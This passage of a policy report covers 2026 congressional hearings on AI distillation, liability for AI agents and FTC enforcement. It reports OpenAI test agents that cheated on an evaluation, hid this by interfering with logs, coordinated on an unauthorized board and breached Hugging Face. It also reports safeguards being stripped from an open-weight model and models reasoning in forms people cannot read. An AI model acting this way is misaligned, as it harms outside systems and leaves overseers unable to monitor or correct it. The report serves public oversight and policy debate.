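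The investigation may already have influenced Anysphere without any new law. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company told the committees it planned to "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. But Anysphere also had a commercial reason to switch, because SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor in August and the two companies were working together on SpaceX's Grok models.

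### Distillation and the shrinking lead

Meserole returned to distillation whenever members asked him about Chinese models. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) explains that a "student" model can acquire a stronger "teacher" model's abilities without its safeguards. A foreign government can then use those abilities against the United States, and criminals can use them if the developer releases the student model openly.

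He also wrote that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against distillation. That is an exaggeration, because a water district that fixes basic weaknesses is safer whether or not anyone distills Claude. Joyce had described criminals who needed no frontier model, and Cable had said that many attackers exploit such weaknesses.

Meserole cited evidence of distillation from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all belong to his forum and compete with the Chinese developers. Stronger evidence came in September, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory. According to Bot Mutiny, it accused six leading Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, probably with their government's awareness. The advisory says developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from.

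Meserole told Vince Fong that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk to about four to six months, from 12 to 18. He thought distillation was part of the reason. Other estimates were similar. In April, Yusuf Mahmood had told the China committee that China was about seven months behind. Cable wrote that the best open-weight models were three to six months behind, but said "a couple months" when he spoke.

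The gap in hacking was also about five months, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report. In September an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Bot Mutiny reports that testers cut the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

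That result is also a problem for Cable's proposal. He wanted American open-weight models with safeguards, but anyone who can download a model can try to remove its safeguards. American models might give companies a supplier they trust more and reduce their dependence on China, but they would not necessarily be harder for criminals to misuse.

It is uncertain how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The joint report attributes "much of" China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, a stronger claim than the advisory's finding that distillation took place. The joint report also cites a Forbes report that American companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese developers.

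The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, offers another explanation in *Two Loops*. It argues that cheap open models spread through factories and logistics networks, where their use produces data that can improve later models. It also found that this open ecosystem helps Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing power, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. If the commission is right, stopping distillation would slow China down but would not restore the old US lead.

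### Why antitrust law came up

A developer running a distillation campaign can spread its requests across several American companies, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. Comparing records could help them recognize it. Meserole said the members of his forum had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. They had not discussed how to counter it.

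Ogles asked whether the law needed reform. Meserole answered that companies needed a clearer sense of what they could and could not do, and Ogles invited the witnesses to send him suggestions. Meserole also asked in writing for guidance on export controls and on whether the public could obtain sensitive information that companies gave the government.

Meserole's request is reasonable if the guidance covers technical signs of an attack, such as suspicious accounts and patterns of requests. Letting the companies decide together whom to serve would be riskier. The forum's six members include the largest American developers, and a joint decision to cut off a customer could hurt a legitimate start-up as easily as a Chinese laboratory. No representative asked Meserole how far the guidance should go.

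### What happened to four of the requests

The table shows the progress of four of the witnesses' requests to Congress and the administration. As of the latest information on each, none had clearly succeeded.

| Request | Made by | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the Securing Open Source Software Act | Cable | A Senate committee approved a version in 2022, but it was not law in June 2026 |
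| Pass the PILLAR Act | Cable | The House passed it in November 2025, but it was not law in June 2026 |
| Fund American open-weight models | Cable | A House subcommittee approved a related bill on September 1, 2026 |
| Clarify antitrust law for work against distillation | Meserole | The executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation in mid-October 2026 |

The Securing Open Source Software Act covers software whose code anyone can use and improve, and which volunteers often maintain. The Senate committee's version would have required the Department of Homeland Security to develop a way for the government to assess the risks of such software, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Homeland Security Panel Approves Cyber And Border Security Bills*. CISA would also have studied whether others could use this method voluntarily. Cable said the act would give the government basic expertise.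 He separately asked for a multi-billion-dollar nonprofit to repair and maintain important open-source projects, which would help overworked volunteers much more than the act would.

The House had passed the PILLAR Act almost seven months before Cable endorsed it to the subcommittee, as a headline from the House Homeland Security Committee shows. The bill's supporters still needed the Senate to pass it.

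The request for open-weight models made more visible progress, in a bill that does not clearly provide what Cable wanted. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* lists the Open-Source AI Leadership Act as a Republican bill that Representative Gabe Evans introduced on August 27, 2026. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved it five days later. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models by identifying barriers and coordinating with companies, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). Cable had asked the government to fund the development of such models. Promoting existing ones would do little about his main complaint, that none of them were at the frontier.

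The idea has supporters outside the subcommittee. Two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposed a legal safe harbour to protect open weights. Ogles, the chairman, already agreed with Cable, having called for an American open-weight strategy before Cable spoke. The PILLAR Act and Evans's bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless they pass first.

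According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by mid-October the administration had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation or used the distillation allegations to add Chinese developers to the Entity List. The list restricts American exports to the companies on it. Zhipu was already listed but had still released a model that rivalled Mythos Preview at hacking.

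Companies were meanwhile taking steps that required no agreement with rivals. Joyce told Ogles that in January Google had taken down a proxy network used by more than 500 groups of attackers, some of them for distillation. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation with Claude, to make it harder to extract the model's reasoning. But a developer that Anthropic shuts out can still try OpenAI or Google, and Meserole's members remained unsure how much they could legally tell one another about such attempts.

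## The Senate hearing of September 2026: who pays when an AI agent hacks a company

In June, nobody could tell Delia Ramirez who would be responsible if an AI agent shut off a city's water by mistake. Between July 9 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. Nobody had told the agents to do this. On September 30, a Senate subcommittee discussed who should pay for that kind of damage.

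### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a test environment that should have kept them away from other organizations' computers. Branch (2026) writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol. TechSpot reports that an internal research prototype was mainly responsible for the incident.

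Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), told the subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorized and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the breach, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

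Painter said the agents had mainly been trying to cheat on the test. They then spent days hiding this, partly by trying to interfere with logs, and the breach was "just an offshoot" of that effort. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. The incident also affected a customer account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, according to the consumer group Public Citizen (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to realize its own agents were running the attack. OpenAI disclosed their role on July 21, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

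OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face without the involvement of Anthropic's models. In separate incidents, as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) explain in *AI Gone Rogue*, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to the working systems of three organizations during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, which the company disclosed around the start of August. Some accounts could give the impression that Anthropic's models took part in the Hugging Face breach. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, for example, mentioned in a single sentence that agents from both companies had hacked into other companies.

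### Five witnesses, none from an AI company

The subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census held the hearing. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had worked on AI with Richard Blumenthal since 2023, chaired the subcommittee, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, was the ranking member. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses. None worked for an AI developer, and Sam Altman had declined Hawley's invitation.

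In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), Painter told senators that they needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems do. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he asked for more of this information to be public, including information on incidents and on what frontier models can do. Kim worried that companies might never report many incidents, so outsiders would not know how common these were.

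For METR's own investigation, two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, Semafor reports. Their 91-page report is the main independent source on what happened. But OpenAI had no legal duty to publish this much detail, Platformer notes. OpenAI had also enlisted the investigators, and they assessed only one part of the incident. Their findings were embarrassing enough that OpenAI evidently did not control them, but another company could refuse to let investigators in.

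Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies "scheming", where a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing its own goals. He told senators that models were improving faster than the methods for controlling them. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites a test in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. These results are good evidence of rapid progress in AI research, but they don't show whether methods for controlling models are improving more slowly.

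Hobbhahn's main request was for "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as a company's employees throughout a model's development. The Hugging Face incident is a strong argument for them. Apollo Research explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier. The government's early access under the June executive order might also have come too late.

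Apollo had been working to become an embedded evaluator, so a legal requirement could bring it work. AI companies had already promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Apollo welcomed this in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), but warned that the promise might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

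He also wanted companies to monitor agents more closely and preserve their "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Close monitoring would have to cover a large share of the agents. If OpenAI had checked ten of its 10,000 agents at random, it would have had almost an even chance of missing all 700 that took part in the breach.

Reading an agent's reasoning may also become harder. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, which they did not fully understand. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet.

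Daniel Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, and forecast the future of AI at OpenAI before he resigned. He saw the breach as a preview of something much larger. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were trying to automate the rest of AI research too. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. If they succeeded, he said, they would have swarms hundreds of times larger than the roughly one thousand agents he attributed to the July attack. People would supervise these agents much as a board of directors supervises a company, relying on explanations written by AI.

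Kokotajlo presented the 50% as a personal guess. He wanted companies to disclose incident logs and the computing power they devote to safety research, which would be useful even if he were wrong about the date. He also suggested making developers put fewer resources into AI that improves itself. That would be far more burdensome, and the case for it depends much more on his forecast.

Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at the industrial security company Dragos, described an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system directed the attacker towards the network that ran the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette thought AI was mostly making familiar attacks faster and easier. He wanted Congress to update the law on sharing threat information and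 to give utilities a clearer federal contact during an attack.

The Monterrey attacker broke the law deliberately, so the case does not raise the difficult question of intent. But it shows that a simple precaution by the victim can stop an AI-assisted attack, which complicates the argument for making the developer pay every time.

### How far existing law reaches

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's July incident. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment that contained the defendant's own confession. His thought experiment illustrated the legal problem that OpenAI's agents, which were not people, had done things for which prosecutors would normally charge a person.

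Ohm thought victims might already have several ways to hold the company responsible. The first was negligence, a claim under state law that someone caused harm by being careless. To win, Hugging Face would generally have to prove four things:

1. OpenAI owed it a duty to take reasonable care.
2. OpenAI failed to take that care.
3. The failure caused the breach.
4. The breach caused a kind of loss for which the law gives compensation.

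The second point looks promising for Hugging Face. OpenAI chose to test hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and Public Citizen argued that the incident arose from the company's own decisions about developing and testing its system. OpenAI also took a week to recognize its own agents, which would not help its defence. The fourth point is harder for Hugging Face, because courts in many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A patient hurt when an agent disabled a hospital's equipment would usually have a stronger claim than a company that had spent a large sum investigating a breach.

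A more basic limit of negligence is that a developer would owe nothing if it had taken every reasonable precaution, even if its agents escaped anyway. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties (Hawthorne).

Ohm's second possibility was product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe compensation for harm caused by a defective product, often to bystanders as well as buyers. But this law normally covers products that a company has sold or distributed, and an unreleased prototype was mainly responsible for the July breach. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had tried to settle that question with the AI LEAD Act of 2025, which would classify AI systems as products, according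 to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was another option. Ohm called the common law, the rules that courts develop case by case, "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He still wanted legislation because he expected the courts to produce years of confusing decisions first.

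### Why hacking law fits agents badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Its basic offence requires someone to access a computer without authorization, or to go beyond the access they have. OpenAI's agents plainly did that at Hugging Face. But prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, so they would have to charge OpenAI or someone who worked there.

Prosecutors would then have to prove intent. Justice Department policy requires them to be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to hack Hugging Face. If the company did not know for a week that its agents were responsible, prosecutors would struggle to show that it knew the relevant facts during the attack. Not knowing would therefore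 help OpenAI in a criminal case, although it would count against the company in a negligence case.

Ohm's thought experiment avoids this difficulty because an employee can form an intention. Courts can hold a company criminally responsible for some crimes its employees commit on its behalf, but they have no equivalent rule for software.

Lawyers disagree about whether the obstacle is permanent. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not consider a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thought that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim not to have known what its agents might do. By that reasoning, later incidents look more careless, and perhaps reckless, but the intent problem isn't fully solved, because knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that they are inside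 a particular company's network.

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested changing the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The Act already lets some victims sue, but they must prove a violation, including the necessary intent, and they cannot use it to sue over negligently designed software. A new right to sue would be of little use against a developer unless Congress changed those provisions too.

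The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. The group did not seek damages, so a ruling in its favor would not decide what OpenAI owed Hugging Face.

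### When the developer would pay regardless of care

Ohm recommended strict liability for the worst cases, which would make a company pay without proof of intent or carelessness. A victim would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm. According to LaCasse, Ohm's proposal covered serious physical injury or death connected to an AI-related cyber incident. Liu reports that it also covered damage to critical infrastructure.

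Courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. The usual reasoning is that whoever chooses to do the activity and profits from it should pay when it injures a stranger. That reasoning suits AI agents if Hawthorne is right that reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Strict liability also spares a victim from proving what a careful AI laboratory would have done, when the developer holds most of the relevant evidence.

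Ohm's proposal might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the hearing. Nobody had reported injuries from the breach, and whether a platform for sharing code counted as critical infrastructure would depend on how Congress defined the term. Hugging Face would still have had to rely on other claims to recover ordinary commercial losses.

Because no AI company testified, senators could not question one about the likely drawbacks of strict liability. One is that companies might investigate incidents less or keep their findings private. OpenAI gave outsiders access to evidence that its agents caused the breach, and under strict liability that evidence would have been most of what a victim needed to win a lawsuit. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring incident reports, as several witnesses wanted, but companies would still have a financial reason to report as little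 as the law allowed.

Another objection is that victims can prevent harm too, as the Monterrey utility did, and a utility would have somewhat less reason to do so if developers had to pay for every successful attack. Courts can often reduce an award when the victim was also at fault, so the objection is more a reason to write the law carefully than to reject it.

Strict liability would also work poorly against companies that cannot pay. A start-up with few assets could cause a disaster and go bankrupt, leaving the victims with nothing. Congress could require insurance, but OpenAI could afford the premiums far more easily than a small rival. Senators had already worried in 2023 about rules that favour the largest companies.

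The problem is worse for the American open-weight models that Jack Cable had asked Congress to support in June. An American developer that had to pay for any harm users caused with altered copies of its model might never release the model, while a Chinese developer would be largely beyond the reach of American courts.

These objections are strongest against a rule that covers all harm. They are weaker against Ohm's version because serious injuries from AI-related cyber incidents have so far been rare enough that a careful developer might be able to insure against them. But his version would exclude most of the incidents that companies had disclosed by September.

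### Would safeguards help China?

Several senators worried more about whether new rules would slow American companies than about who would pay. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life, and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, saw policymakers as "between a rock and a hard place", because slower development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits.

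Gallego doubted that premise. He asked why China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let AI agents operate unchecked in an economy and society it controls tightly. Helen Toner had made a related point to the House in 2025, when she described the rules China already imposes on its AI industry.

Gallego's argument is plausible, but control over what the public sees does not guarantee good safety practice inside a company. The Chinese government has an obvious interest in controlling agents that could spread banned material or disrupt its own networks. It might still let a favoured laboratory take large risks in private, as OpenAI did with its prototype, if it thought the United States was about to win.

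Ernst's argument was about a pause, which Hawley's liability proposal would not require. A company that had to pay for damage could continue its research if it accepted the risk. The extra cost might slow it down, but nobody at the hearing offered an estimate. Ernst's argument was more relevant to Kokotajlo's proposal to limit the resources for self-improving AI. Kokotajlo thought such limits could also slow frontier AI in China. That is more likely if Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, as Chris Meserole had suggested in June, than if they can make the same advances alone.

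Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting and information sharing rather than choosing between speed and safety. Democrats mostly wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews, and Blumenthal urged support for the testing bill that he and Hawley had introduced the year before.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley told the hearing that the rule should be "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability. Krishnan also reported that Hawley was pushing for strict liability for developers. But the bill Hawley was preparing appears to require proof of fault.

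According to Roll Call, Hawley announced his plans for a bill on September 29, the day before the hearing. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking applied to companies, and to users who deployed an agent to commit crimes. Hawley had chosen these main elements before Ohm or anyone else testified. On October 1, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the bill as the AI Agent Accountability Act in a news release distributed by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) said that day that the bill had been introduced, but LaCasse wrote on October 2 that the senators planned to introduce it.

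A more detailed list of provisions appeared in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). It says the bill would amend the CFAA in three ways:

- An operator would be criminally and civilly liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack.
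- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire in hacking offences.

This report is not fully reliable on wording, which matters here because its test for developers, "should have known", is closer to negligence than to the recklessness that Roll Call described. Recklessness normally means that someone was aware of a serious risk and took it anyway, while a careless developer might never have noticed the risk. The report also says Hobbhahn warned that models might, within 12 months, develop a language people cannot understand, when he had said that this happened 12 months earlier.

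Either version would make it easier to act against OpenAI than the current CFAA does, because the government would no longer have to prove that someone at the company intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, and it knew they might be able to hack because it was testing that ability. A case would probably depend on whether OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring were reasonable.

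The table compares the bill, as these reports describe it, with Ohm's proposal for strict liability.

| Case | Hawley-Murphy bill | Ohm's strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a company's test breach another company | The company could be liable as operator, developer or both, if it was at fault | Probably not covered without serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure |
| A criminal uses an agent to attack a water utility, and people are badly hurt | The criminal is liable; the developer is too if its safeguards were inadequate | The developer pays for the injuries even if it was careful |
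| An agent defending a water system shuts it down by mistake | Probably nobody, because no hacking took place | Possibly covered, depending on how Congress defines a cyber incident |

The last case was Ramirez's. Four months after she raised it, the leading Senate proposal still did not clearly answer her question.

The criminal penalties are the most contentious part of the bill. Murphy said that executives could go to prison if their products caused damage. Executives would certainly take that threat seriously, but a prison sentence for something they merely should have known would be severe by the standards of American criminal law, which usually requires more than ordinary carelessness. Civil liability on the same terms would be easier to justify. Bailey raised a different doubt, that laws like the CFAA are meant to be neutral about technology and that amending it with a special rule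 for AI might not help.

### The "morally binding" accord

On the day Hawley announced his plans, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met privately with AI executives. The White House then published the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", an accord signed by several heads of leading AI companies. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies declared that each was responsible for developing its own technology safely, and the document described layers of controls and audits they should put in place. LaCasse calls the result a voluntary testing regime.

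The accord and the bill define responsibility differently. Under the accord, a company accepts a duty to build safe systems and largely supervises itself. The bill would allow the government to take a company to court after its agents had hacked someone. The accord might do more to prevent an incident, if companies keep their promises, because it covers audits and controls during development. But it provides no compensation for victims if companies break those promises.

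Breaking a moral commitment is not itself illegal, but it could have legal consequences through one of the routes Ohm mentioned. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the promised controls would be taking some risk. The commission would have to choose to bring a case, however, and a company that openly abandoned the accord would be harder to accuse of deception.

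Kim told the hearing that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments and had to make sure they were not "empty declarations". Hawley complained that AI executives admitted their products were out of control, denied responsibility, and asked for an antitrust exemption and the chance to write the regulations themselves. The exemption Hawley described would go much further than the clearer antitrust guidance on distillation that Meserole had asked for in June. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was working with both parties on legislation that would "materially" raise safety standards.

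Hawley's position was closer to the administration's than his tone suggested. By October 10 the White House was promoting lawsuits instead of new rules as the way to keep AI safe, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But experts doubted that American law covered rogue agents, the gap Ohm had described. An administration that relies on lawsuits has good reason to want Congress to specify who can sue whom, and for what.

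Three days earlier, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties harmed by an AI agent to sue its developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

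## The House hearing of December 2026: whether existing law is enough

On December 2, 2026, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee discussed how the government should respond when AI systems break into computers. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers had done this over the previous six months. The panels were Nancy Mace's cybersecurity subcommittee and another that covers economic growth, energy and regulation (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026).

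Republicans still ran the committee, but Democrats had won the midterm elections a month earlier, so members on both sides were arguing partly about what the next Congress should do.

### Burlison's question and the Democrats' promise

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate before Congress wrote new ones. He pointed to laws against fraud, theft and unauthorized access to computers. The laws on unauthorized access require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove when nobody told an agent to hack anything. He also doubted that Congress could keep up, because a regulation might take two or three years to develop and the technology would probably look entirely different by then.

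That is a good objection to rules about a particular kind of model or test, but a much weaker one to a duty to report a break-in, which would make sense however the model worked. Burlison was also open to some new law, since he wanted stronger federal privacy protections against AI developers' use of personal data.

Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said that companies building models capable of such breaches had to be responsible for securing their own systems. They could not call the models too strong or unpredictable to control, he said, "if they leave gaps in their own systems." Democrats promised to investigate the companies and place new constraints on them from January. Investigations are easier to deliver, because under current rules the Oversight Committee's chair can issue subpoenas alone. A bill such as the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican had outlined in November,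 would also need the support of the Senate and the president.

White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Mace suggested private organizations might have to lead the work on stronger safeguards. The majority's summary, which Targeted News Service distributed, was headlined "Federal Government Must Adapt to Evolving AI-Enabled Cyber Incidents". Frost would probably have said that the companies must adapt.

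### Enforce first or legislate first

None of the four witnesses worked for a developer of frontier models. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, had been chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He urged Congress to "put our existing laws to work" through its own oversight and through more aggressive action by agencies, above all the FTC. Others had described the breach of Hugging Face as AI going "rogue", but Chilson said that it and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and the law could require them to do so with reasonable care.

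The events of July support Chilson's view of who was responsible, since OpenAI chose to reduce its models' safeguards and to launch thousands of agents at once. Deciding how much care is enough is harder if, as Marius Hobbhahn told senators in September, models were improving faster than the methods for controlling them. Chilson said that if current law gave developers "too little reason to avoid catastrophic harms", the next step could be a clearly defined duty to take reasonable measures against grave risks from frontier AI.

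Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, wanted Congress to act now. He asked it to require companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and give independent evaluators enough access to check safeguards and track the pace of development. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had gone further, asking for binding government standards, independent audits of the models, and continued freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

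Plummer's first request would not have prevented the July breach, and it might make such breaches more common. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking ability when its agents escaped. A law that required more of these tests without saying how to contain them would create more chances for the same accident. His request for evaluators inside the laboratories, which Hobbhahn had also made, is a better response to the incident.

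Chilson and Plummer both wanted to hold developers responsible for what their agents do. They disagreed mainly about whether the government should find out what existing law can achieve before adding to it. Waiting does little harm if the next incident resembles the July breach, in which nobody is reported to have been hurt, but a lot of harm if an agent disables a hospital.

The other two witnesses were more concerned with the victims. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at the security company Palo Alto Networks, said there was "too much data, and it's moving too fast for humans alone" to spot attacks and react. He wanted security teams to let AI detect and contain attacks autonomously, and said too few organizations had adopted such tools, which his company sells. His argument about speed is sound, but an agent that can isolate a computer without human approval could also cut off a city's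 water by mistake, as Delia Ramirez had feared in June.

Nicholas Leiserson, who heads the cybersecurity centre at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, used three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage as examples. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), he told members that the country needed leadership from Congress "more than any time in my career" to strengthen its institutions. Mace had suggested that private organizations take the lead, but Leiserson said many lacked the resources and the government had to support them. He also said the government had a very narrow view of attacks on private companies because it had not carried out a reporting law Congress passed in 2022.

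### How Section 5 reaches a developer

Chilson's case rested on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. Deception means a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

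1. It causes consumers substantial injury, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC has long used both ideas against companies with poor security. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it pursue the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole the payment details of hundreds of thousands of guests. A case against an AI developer that stored its customers' conversations carelessly would be similar.

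The July breach fits the FTC's unfairness test less well. The FTC could argue that OpenAI acted unfairly by testing hacking agents in a sandbox that failed to contain them. But the known victims were businesses, and the first condition requires the FTC to show that consumers also suffered substantial injury, or probably would have. The other two conditions are easier to meet. Hugging Face's users could not have avoided the danger, because they had no way of knowing about the test. OpenAI might reply that measuring hacking ability benefits everyone, but a better sandbox would have preserved that benefit.

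Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, interprets that condition strictly. In 2024, before he became chair, he dissented from the agency's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that the agency should not punish a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. Under his leadership, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order by the end of 2025, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

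That reasoning would help a developer whose customers misuse its model, as the Chinese group misused Claude Code in 2025, but not OpenAI in the July breach, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

Ferguson had also told lawmakers in May 2025 that the FTC would step in only after problems occurred, according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* described an agency that appeared to have largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products could do.

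### The FTC investigation

The incidents of summer 2026 changed the agency's behaviour. On September 25 Ferguson said that it was too early for new laws and that companies were using humanlike language about agents to avoid blame. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This comparison does not account for the July breach, in which nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

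Five days later, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC was already investigating. On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that agencies use to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC also planned to make top executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News.

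Chilson was therefore recommending something the FTC had begun to do seven weeks earlier. The agency's interest in marketing suggests that it may be comparing what the companies promised with what they did. Deception would be the easier case to bring, because the FTC would not have to prove substantial injury.

METR's place in the investigation is odder, because it evaluates models rather than building them, and its president was describing the July breach to senators on the day the news appeared. The FTC may only want METR's evidence. But Plummer asked Congress for stronger protection for evaluators, and some evaluators may hesitate to examine the next incident if doing so puts them under federal investigation.

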